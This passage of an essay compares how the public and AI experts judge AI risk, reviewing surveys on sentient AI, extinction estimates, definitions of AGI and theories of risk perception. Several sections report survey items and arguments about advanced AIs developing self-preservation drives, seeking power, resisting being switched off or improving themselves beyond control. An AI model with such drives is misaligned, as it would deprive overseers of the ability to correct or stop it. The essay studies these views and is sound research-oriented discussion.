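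It is also unclear whether the respondents were judging feelings or abilities. Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups which tasks an AI could perform at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The list contained no task that most of the researchers thought required it.

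Someone who believes that only a machine with feelings could do a judge's work will assume that an AI with subjective experience is more capable than one without it, and may call it more dangerous for that reason. They would be judging danger by the AI's level of capability rather than its kind, and treating feelings as a sign of high capability. Most researchers don't make this assumption, so for them the statement is closer to a question about feelings alone. This could account for some of the 13-point gap between the groups.

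The public's belief about therapists may not last. In 2023, only 15% of Public First's respondents thought AI could provide therapy or counselling at a human level. In Pew's 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Someone who believes that therapy requires feelings, and whose friend confides in a chatbot every night, may decide that the chatbot isn't doing a therapist's job, that therapy never required feelings, or that the chatbot has feelings after all. If they decide it has feelings, and they are like most of Dreksler's lay respondents, they would consider the chatbot more dangerous even though it hadn't changed.

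A machine that could feel might develop compassion as easily as resentment, so it isn't obvious why feelings should make it dangerous. Neither group reached a consensus on whether systems with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity, but large majorities in both thought such systems should be accountable for their actions. That suggests many people think of them more as beings that make choices than as tools.

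The two groups barely differed on when such systems would exist. Some respondents estimated the probability for given years, and others gave the year by which a given probability would be reached. These are the median answers:

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
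| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two types of forecast, they found no significant difference between the groups' median dates. The dates in the table may be somewhat early, because respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never". The public was more likely than the researchers to think that AI would never have subjective experience. So if the public is more worried about machines that can feel, it isn't because it expects them sooner.

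The forecasts also suggest that lay people can worry about AI without believing it has feelings. In May 2024, the typical member of the public saw only a 5% chance that any AI with subjective experience existed. Three months later, about half of US adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Some were no doubt worried about future machines, but many were worried about job losses and inaccurate information, which AI can cause without feeling anything.

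Even if people did draw a line at subjective experience, they might not be able to tell when an AI had it. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance of being able to tell was only 60%.

Dreksler's team recruited its public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and this may have made the public look calmer than it is. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to a Prolific sample, recruited with the site's option for representative samples, and to another sample that matched the population more closely. Of the Prolific users, 11% thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17% of the other group. The Prolific users also saw AI as less threatening, averaging 4.47 on a seven-point scale against 4.72. They were more educated and more familiar with AI, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample,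 but such differences did not reliably explain the gap in attitudes. The 59% in Dreksler's survey may therefore be too low, but we can't tell by how much because AIMS did not include the same statement.

### Thinking, feeling and wanting

Herd's "real AGI" has goals and acts on them, while Dreksler asked about the ability to perceive and feel. People seem to judge these two abilities separately. Psychologists call the study of such judgements *mind perception*, and a standard starting point is a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, which *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* also summarises. Participants compared the mental capacities of characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Two dimensions explained most of the differences between the characters. *Experience* includes feeling hunger, fear and pain, while *agency* includes planning and self-control. Participants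 credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and the robot with some agency and almost no experience.

A machine that pursued its own goals relentlessly but felt nothing would have the traits that worry Herd, but not the one in Dreksler's statement. The reverse would be true of a machine that suffered but never did anything. So the 59% who considered feeling machines more dangerous support Herd's account only if people assume that a machine with feelings would also have its own goals. Science fiction readers may well assume this, because machines in science fiction usually have both.

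The 2023 AIMS survey suggests that people don't always link having feelings with seeking power in AI. Pauketat and colleagues asked how far current language models had each of 14 capacities, then used factor analysis to find which answers tend to rise and fall together across respondents. They found three clusters. One consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions. Another, which they called self-direction, consisted mainly of seeking power, having motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals. The largest included thinking analytically, being rational, being friendly with humans and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. An item's loading on a cluster is close to 1 when answers to it closely follow that cluster. Seeking power had a loading of 0.86 on self-direction, while the two items about feelings had loadings of only about 0.25 on it.

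The biggest difference from the 2007 study is that agency split in two, with people distinguishing a model that thinks well from one that wants things. This is roughly Herd's distinction between an impressive chatbot and a real AGI, which suggests that ordinary people can make it too.

But it does not follow that people fear a model with drives of its own. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mind to language models saw AI as *less* threatening. This is only weak evidence against a fear of machines with minds, because the measure of mind averaged 14 capacities, many of them flattering. Someone who enjoys using ChatGPT and considers it friendly, rational and respectful of human values will score high on mind perception and probably see little threat. Only three of the items are clearly about the model's own drives. Comparing those three with perceived threat would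 be more useful, but the published correlation covers only the average of all 14.

Pauketat and colleagues also note that seeing a mind in AI might make people less afraid, or that fear might make them less willing to see a mind there. They call for experiments to test this.

A comparison between two AIMS questionnaires from 2023 comes closer to an experiment. The main questionnaire had questions about whether "sentient" AIs might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations, and the supplementary one had the same questions without the word "sentient". People who read about sentient AIs saw them as more threatening, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. The comparison is imperfect because the main questionnaire was largely about the moral treatment of AIs, while the supplement was about safety and risk. But questions about risk would probably make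 people more fearful, so this difference is unlikely to explain the result and may even have hidden part of the effect.

We still learn little from the comparison about which trait people were reacting to. Respondents may take "sentient" to mean a machine that suffers, but they may also picture a highly intelligent one that resents its owners, as in films. To separate these traits, researchers would have to describe two machines with the same abilities, one with goals but no feelings and one with feelings but no goals.

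### Evidence for a boundary at "real AGI"

Dreksler's survey and the AIMS comparison indicate that lay people see more danger in an AI when someone describes it as able to feel. The hypothesis requires the stronger claim that they see little serious danger in an AI without such a trait. This claim is an inference, and most of the evidence is against it. For example, the German public in Brauner's study rated criminal misuse of AI as riskier than conscious AI.

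The strongest evidence for a boundary would be that people who aren't worried say it's because real AGI is a long way off. Herd thinks most people who publicly dismiss the risk of extinction give this reason. Dupont and colleagues polled the general public in March 2023. Among respondents with an opinion, about half put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years below 1%. When those who considered it highly unlikely were asked why, only 9% said that advanced AI would not exist within the hundred years, whereas 53% said that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation. In the same poll, 77% of respondents were worried about nuclear war and 56% about AI.

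The lay people who dismissed extinction mostly seem to have expected powerful AI fairly soon and to have been more worried about other things. Herd might object that the answer that AGI will never arrive within the century leaves out people who expect it in 2100 and are calm because that is so far away. There can't have been many such people, though, because the median respondent expected human-level AGI in the 2030s.

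Respondents still mentioned ordinary harms when asked about the risks of advanced AI in particular. Unemployment was the most common concern, at 44%, followed by more dangerous military robots at 34%. About 30% worried that an advanced AI might try to take over or destroy civilisation, and the same share worried that it would spread misinformation.

If some lay people do have a boundary, "AGI" is probably the wrong name for it. Public First's respondents had different standards for intelligence and consciousness. They most often said an AI would be as smart as a human if it could hold a conversation. For it to count as conscious, 58% said it would have to experience emotions and 49% said it would have to feel pain. Only 8% thought the most advanced AI could feel pain, while 66% thought a goldfish could. Many people could therefore agree that AI had become as intelligent as a human adult and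 still think it lacked something important. Public First did not ask whether they would also regard such an AI as safe.

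## How experts disagree among themselves about dangerous AI

AI specialists disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Both know the technology well, so technical knowledge can't explain the difference. To find out why such experts disagree, Field asked 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in machine learning about the beliefs behind their estimates.

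### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk. Ratings of some statements were positively correlated, and Field groups those statements into two clusters of belief.

In the first cluster, "AI as a controllable tool", people expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. They think warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Field defined AGI for all participants as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control,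 and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These are the average ratings for seven of the statements:

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
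| Existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and industry engineers are two points apart, half the scale, on whether the risks are overstated. But they are only about a third of a point apart on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, and all three groups lean towards thinking they will, so the calmer experts can imagine an AI with drives of its own. They disagree more about whether people could still switch such a system off.

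The two clusters are also looser than their labels suggest. The industry group tended to agree both that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. Different engineers may have agreed with each statement, or some may have thought "advanced" AIs were further off than "future" ones. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think the headlines exaggerate a risk and still want competent people working on it. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, but at a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

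The sample is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, of whom only eight would be safety researchers and 14 would work in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14.

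Even then, the safety researchers would have been well below the other groups, so the direction of the gap is probably right. But its size is unreliable, and so is any claim about "industry" based on 14 people.

Other evidence suggests that people at the leading AI companies are more worried than Field's industry group. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that development. They chose to sign, so the statement doesn't show what the average employee thinks. But such a large number of signatories is hard to reconcile with the view that safety researchers worry while the engineers building the systems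 see only a tool.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn an AI off. Among those less familiar with it, 41% agreed. However, most such correlations in the survey are weak. Familiarity with another safety concept, instrumental convergence, had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. A handful of safety researchers who know all the terms and reject all the sceptical statements could produce a good part of that correlation. Giving people a short text about AI to read hardly changed their views, whether or not it discussed catastrophic risk.

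### Two surveys that seem to contradict each other

Two much larger studies seem to give opposite accounts of what experts fear. In the Delphi study described earlier, Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, O'Donovan's colleague Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

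The studies selected different kinds of expert. Saeri's team looked for people with experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, safety organisation or think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Each expert estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, so those who rated the danger of AI-assisted weapons were mostly people who work on that subject.

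O'Donovan's team, at University College London (UCL), surveyed a much broader group. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between 2020 and early 2024. These included scientists who merely applied AI tools in other fields and social scientists who studied the effects of AI. The team invited 99,516 of them to take part in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Some 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many may never have had a professional reason to think about catastrophe. The survey is therefore better evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think about than of how large the risks are.

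The studies' questions differed even more than their respondents did. For each risk, the Delphi experts had to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a catastrophe unlikely but not impossible would still put a few points on it. The UCL respondents answered in their own words but had to choose one main worry. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of widespread fraud might reasonably write "fraud". The same person could therefore contribute to the alarming result in the Delphi study and the reassuring result in the UCL study.

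How much the experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel agreed depended on the question. They estimated a high chance of catastrophe from many of the same risks, but their answers varied widely when they were asked to choose the three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, but by only 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). AI with dangerous capabilities was chosen by 21.6%, although it had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe.

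The studies also counted different harms. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. A type of fraud that cost 25 billion dollars a year would count as a catastrophe if an expert added up the losses over five years, even if it killed nobody, though few people would call it an existential risk. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

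We can therefore learn little about AGI from the "18 of 24" headline. The experts thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons, but the others were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, none of which requires a machine with its own goals. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, the researchers write that under most established risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable". In their paper, they more cautiously describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks above or below 10%.

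The UCL figure of 3.4% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They read 3,718 responses and gave each up to three labels. Besides "existential risk", they used "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). They put one person's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable under "disempowerment", though many safety researchers would call that an existential risk. If no answer had two of these labels, the five categories together would cover 12% of responses, more than any single category in the survey.

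Even so, concerns about use were more common. Almost a quarter of the responses mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried instead about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". Misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were also more common concerns than existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers worry mainly about how people deploy AI and the harm that results. That seems right as a description of what came to mind first, but it doesn't show that the researchers considered catastrophe negligible, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

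### What happened to the 5% estimate

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues. In one version of a question about existential risk, it asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or strip it of power in a similarly severe and lasting way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

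The gap between the median and the mean shows how divided the researchers were. If 80 out of 100 people put the risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 60%, the median is 2% but the mean is 13.6%, which nobody in the group believes. News reports usually gave the median from AI Impacts, whereas the Delphi study reported means, so a reader who compares "5%" with "21.5%" is comparing different averages, harms and experts. Neither average shows that a minority think disaster is fairly likely.

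Small changes in wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction, and the median answer was 10%, double the median for the broader question. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The more specific question probably made the danger easier to picture. These estimates are better treated as rough expressions of concern than as forecasts.

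Some critics object to asking for such a probability at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that asking experts for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of their views. But an open-ended question misses risks that people take seriously but don't put first.

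The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. When researchers asked people attending a talk about AI risk at Harvard almost the same question, the average answer before the talk was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years since the AI Impacts survey.

More recent surveys of researchers in general measured what they want done, so we can't tell from them whether the 5% has changed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the 2024 UCL survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Wanting to slow or stop development is a stronger position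 than opposing maximum speed, yet it had more support in the later survey than the weaker position had in the earlier one. This would fit with growing concern, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they can't establish a trend.

Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% but no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People sometimes quote these estimates side by side as if they were comparable, though they differ in time frame and conditions. Someone who expects governments to step in, for example, could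 accept Williams's figure and still give a much lower overall estimate.

### Experts who treat general intelligence as a threshold

These surveys count against the hypothesis that experts see danger growing by degrees. Many experts who are not worried seem to reason in the way the hypothesis attributes to the public. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

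For people who hold this view, steady improvement in today's models is no reason for alarm, because the models are improving at the wrong thing. The UCL results fit this pattern. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, but of only 2% of those who did. The believers were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, though only 5% of them did so. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing that AGI is coming doesn't reliably make researchers cautious.

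Dividing AI systems by kind can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In the 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks. On this view, a system without it can accumulate a huge collection of skills for familiar problems, but can't enter an unfamiliar field, work out how that field operates and invent the methods it needs. Ruthenis points to humans as evidence. Our ancestors did not evolve to do physics or build rockets, but some general ability let us do both, and no other animal has come close.

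If Ruthenis is right, a model without general intelligence might become steadily more capable and useful for years without threatening anyone's control of the world, and then a successor with general intelligence could become dangerous very quickly. Developers could learn little about the successor from safety tests on earlier models, because those models worked differently. Ruthenis considers the problem unforgiving because developers could not find out whether their methods worked until they had built a system that really needed to be safe.

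Others reply that no such property is missing. They think language models can already reason about problems they haven't seen before, though unreliably, and need only better memory, fewer errors and the ability to stay on track for longer. Humans also vary in these ways, and nobody thinks that a person with a poor memory lacks general intelligence. Our success compared with other animals may owe as much to language and accumulated culture as to a special mental ability, since a human raised alone in a forest would not invent rockets. If they are right, we can learn about future systems by studying present ones, and danger should increase in steps that we can at least partly observe.

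Recent progress has made the first position harder to defend but hasn't refuted it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results produced by AI. Finding proofs that mathematicians had not found looks like the inventive ability Ruthenis had in mind. Either the models have general intelligence, and it arrived without an obvious overnight change in how dangerous they were, or systems without it can do far more than one would expect from the argument. A defender could say that mathematics is unusual because a model can check its own work there, and that the real test is an unfamiliar problem with no clear right answer.

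A third possibility is that capability grows smoothly but danger does not. *Pacing the Frontier* raises the concern that AI will soon automate AI research, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. As a simplified example, suppose every unit of progress leads to a further *r* units, which lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 units when *r* is 0.5, 10 when *r* is 0.9 and 100 when *r* is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit, even though nothing special happens inside the system between 0.99 and 1. Someone can therefore expect a sudden jump in danger without believing in a special property called general intelligence.

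### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides of this argument focus on the wrong thing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes could kill people. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable model can't do much if nobody has connected it to a bank, a laboratory or a weapon, and people decide what to connect it to.

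One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving up a password. When a model writes a persuasive email, it isn't always possible to tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful part may be a link that somebody adds later. Making the model worse at writing persuasive emails would also make it worse at marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer defences closer to the harm, such as email filters and secure web browsers. They are drawing the line by how AI is used, and O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see the technology in a similar way.

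The researchers' other answers complicate this interpretation. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents wanted to hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. Someone can think that danger comes from use and still blame the maker, as we sometimes do with cars or medicines. The Delphi experts went further, considering developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks. They assigned only minimal or moderate responsibility to the people affected by AI.

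Saeri and colleagues also argue that for risks such as weapons and misaligned AI, action by the businesses and people who use a model "would come too late" or be too small to prevent the worst harms. This is their main practical disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. An email filter can stop a phishing message after a criminal has written it, and if a few get through, the damage is limited. There is no comparable filter for a new pathogen. The argument from deployment is strongest for frequent, small harms and weakest where a single failure would be a disaster. It also depends on people keeping control over what AI systems can reach, which Field's respondents disagreed about.

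### Whether a definition of AGI gives a yes or a score

Experts who disagree about how close AGI is may be looking at the same model and using different definitions. The UCL researchers gave no definition when they asked whether AGI was inevitable, so we don't know what the half of respondents who agreed meant by it. Field's definition is unusually demanding, because most people would accept a machine as generally intelligent long before it outperformed the world's best scientists.

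Three other definitions come up often. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they can handle. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. There are three higher levels, the last of which is a superhuman system that outperforms everybody. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision, and each counts for up to 10% of the total score.

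| Definition | Type of test | Verdict on models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes or no | Gives no verdict; a model must be highly autonomous and better than people at most paid work |
| Morris and colleagues | Five levels | ChatGPT was an "emerging" AGI in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score out of 100% | GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60% |

OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on two matters of degree, although it appears to separate systems by kind. Somebody must decide how autonomous is "highly" and how much work is "most". The definition also depends partly on the economy, so a model could come to qualify because it improved or because the kinds of work that people get paid for changed. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers, which suggests that the model would not have met the definition,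 although those staff do only a small part of the world's valuable work.

Morris and colleagues avoid the argument over when AGI arrives by dividing it into levels of capability, so anyone who says "this isn't AGI yet" has to say which level they mean. They treat autonomy separately from capability, because people can use a very capable model as a tool that acts only when asked, or as an agent that acts by itself. They link different risks to each way of using it, so in their framework the danger depends on both how capable a model is and how people use it.

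The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are less exact than they look. Very different systems can get the same total, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so GPT-5's much higher total came entirely from other abilities. Neither model would help a user who needs an assistant to remember last week's work. The scores also don't cover the much stronger models that developers have released since.

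None of the three was designed to measure danger. A model that scored 60% could help someone make a weapon if it was strong in the relevant parts of biology, while one that scored 95% might be no help. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and define AGI separately from "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new and deadly pathogen. An expert could therefore believe that AGI is decades away but that a model able to cause a catastrophe is possible next year.

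## Theories of why lay people and experts judge risk differently

Experts and the public disagreed about the dangers of technology long before AI, most famously over nuclear power. Researchers proposed several explanations for those disagreements, and we can compare what each predicts about AI with the surveys. None of the explanations requires lay people and experts to be thinking of different systems.

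### Dread and the unknown

The best-known explanation comes from psychologists in Oregon. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Their method became known as the *psychometric approach*. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for patterns in the ratings.

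The same psychologists compared lay people with experts in *Rating the Risks*. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club, a community service organisation. Everyone ordered 30 hazards by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a hazard 20 times as risky got 200. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked surgery, swimming and X-rays higher than the lay groups did.

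The psychologists found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to use "risk" to mean the number of people a hazard kills in a year. The lay groups' scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

For nuclear power, much of the difference came from what people expected in a very bad year. Almost 40% of respondents thought a disastrous year would kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter thought it would kill at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening each year, assuming 100 reactors. Some of the gap may be because respondents counted later deaths from cancer, which the 3,300 figure excludes.

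Expected deaths per year are the number of deaths an accident would cause multiplied by its annual probability. For the official worst case, that gives 3,300 ÷ 2,000,000, or less than 0.002 deaths a year. An accident that killed 100,000 people would still add only 0.05 deaths a year at the same odds. So the lay groups can't have ranked nuclear power first only because they imagined a bigger accident. They must also have doubted the odds or thought that expected deaths left out something important. The second view is reasonable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that expected deaths are the standard measure in several branches of risk research, but other measures are possible. A hazard that kills one person every year has the same expected deaths as one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, and a town might prefer the first.

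To find out what else mattered, the psychologists asked all four groups to rate the hazards on nine traits, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. Factor analysis reduced the nine traits to two factors, *dread* (how uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems) and *unknown* (how new, hard to observe or poorly understood it is). Ratings of dread and deadliness, along with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the risk scores of League members and students almost perfectly, but none of the nine traits predicted the experts' scores.

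But the experts had rated the traits much as everyone else did. They agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and hard to control, but didn't count this towards its risk.

AI has much in common with nuclear power as lay people saw it in the 1970s, so the theory predicts that they will consider AI very risky. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction. They asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT), to rate seven digital hazards, including phishing, identity theft, internet browsing and generative AI. Generative AI scored high on dread and stood out as the most unknown of the seven. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky overall.

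Unfamiliarity seems to have mattered little. Workers who dreaded a hazard more also tended to consider it riskier, but the link between "unknown" and risk was weak and sometimes absent. The choice of hazards also made AI look safer by comparison. Identity theft is a crime and so harmful by definition, whereas Carbone and colleagues described generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. Workers could consider generative AI less risky than identity theft and still be careful with it.

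The theory may work better for more advanced AI. If it does, lay people could fear AGI much more than chatbots without putting it in a separate category, because AGI sounds harder to control and more likely to cause a catastrophe, which are both differences of degree. A poll that found far more fear of AGI wouldn't show whether people saw it as a different kind of thing or just as worse on the same scales. To find out, researchers would have to collect dread ratings for several AI systems and check whether calling one of them "AGI" made it seem more dangerous than its dread rating would predict.

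### Whether people would agree with experts if they knew more

According to the *knowledge-deficit account*, lay people are more worried because they know less, and would agree with the experts if someone explained the technology to them. This theory appeals to anyone who wants to promote a technology, because it treats public opposition as a problem that education can solve.

The nuclear study gives some support to the theory that lay people judge risk differently because they know less. Many people expected a far deadlier accident than the official assessment allowed for, and better information might have changed their minds if they believed it. But the lay groups and the experts already agreed on the characteristics of nuclear power, so ignorance of those characteristics can't explain why they ranked it so differently.

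Research on other hazards also suggests that knowledge can increase concern. *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, describes a 1994 study of experts on nuclear waste and radiation. They rated the risks of nuclear technology as low, but they rated the risk of radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as high as the public did. They may have been right about both, in which case their knowledge made them less worried than the public about nuclear technology but not about radon. Similarly, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported in 2007 that scientists worried more than the American public about pollution and long-term health problems from nanotechnology, while the public worried more about lost jobs and an arms race.

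If lay people worry more about AI than experts do because they know less about it, concern should fall as knowledge rises. In most surveys of both groups, AI experts are more optimistic than the public, which fits this theory, but comparisons within each group often don't. Among the machine-learning researchers Field surveyed, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Young Americans use AI more than older ones and are more likely to expect it to harm society.

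In the Italian study, workers with more technical experience did not always dread digital threats less. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by how they rated the hazards, and IT workers made up a larger share of two of them. Both of these groups found digital threats relatively familiar, but one had the lowest dread of the four, while the other had fairly high dread and the highest self-rated expertise.

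This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the workers rated their own expertise in cybersecurity and the groups overlapped heavily. The study's measure of separation between the groups averaged only 0.10, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct groups. IT workers were also more inclined than other workers to think they were safer than people of the same age and IT skills. Some of them may be right, but on average people can't be safer than others just like them, so overconfidence is probably part of the reason people with more expertise worry less.

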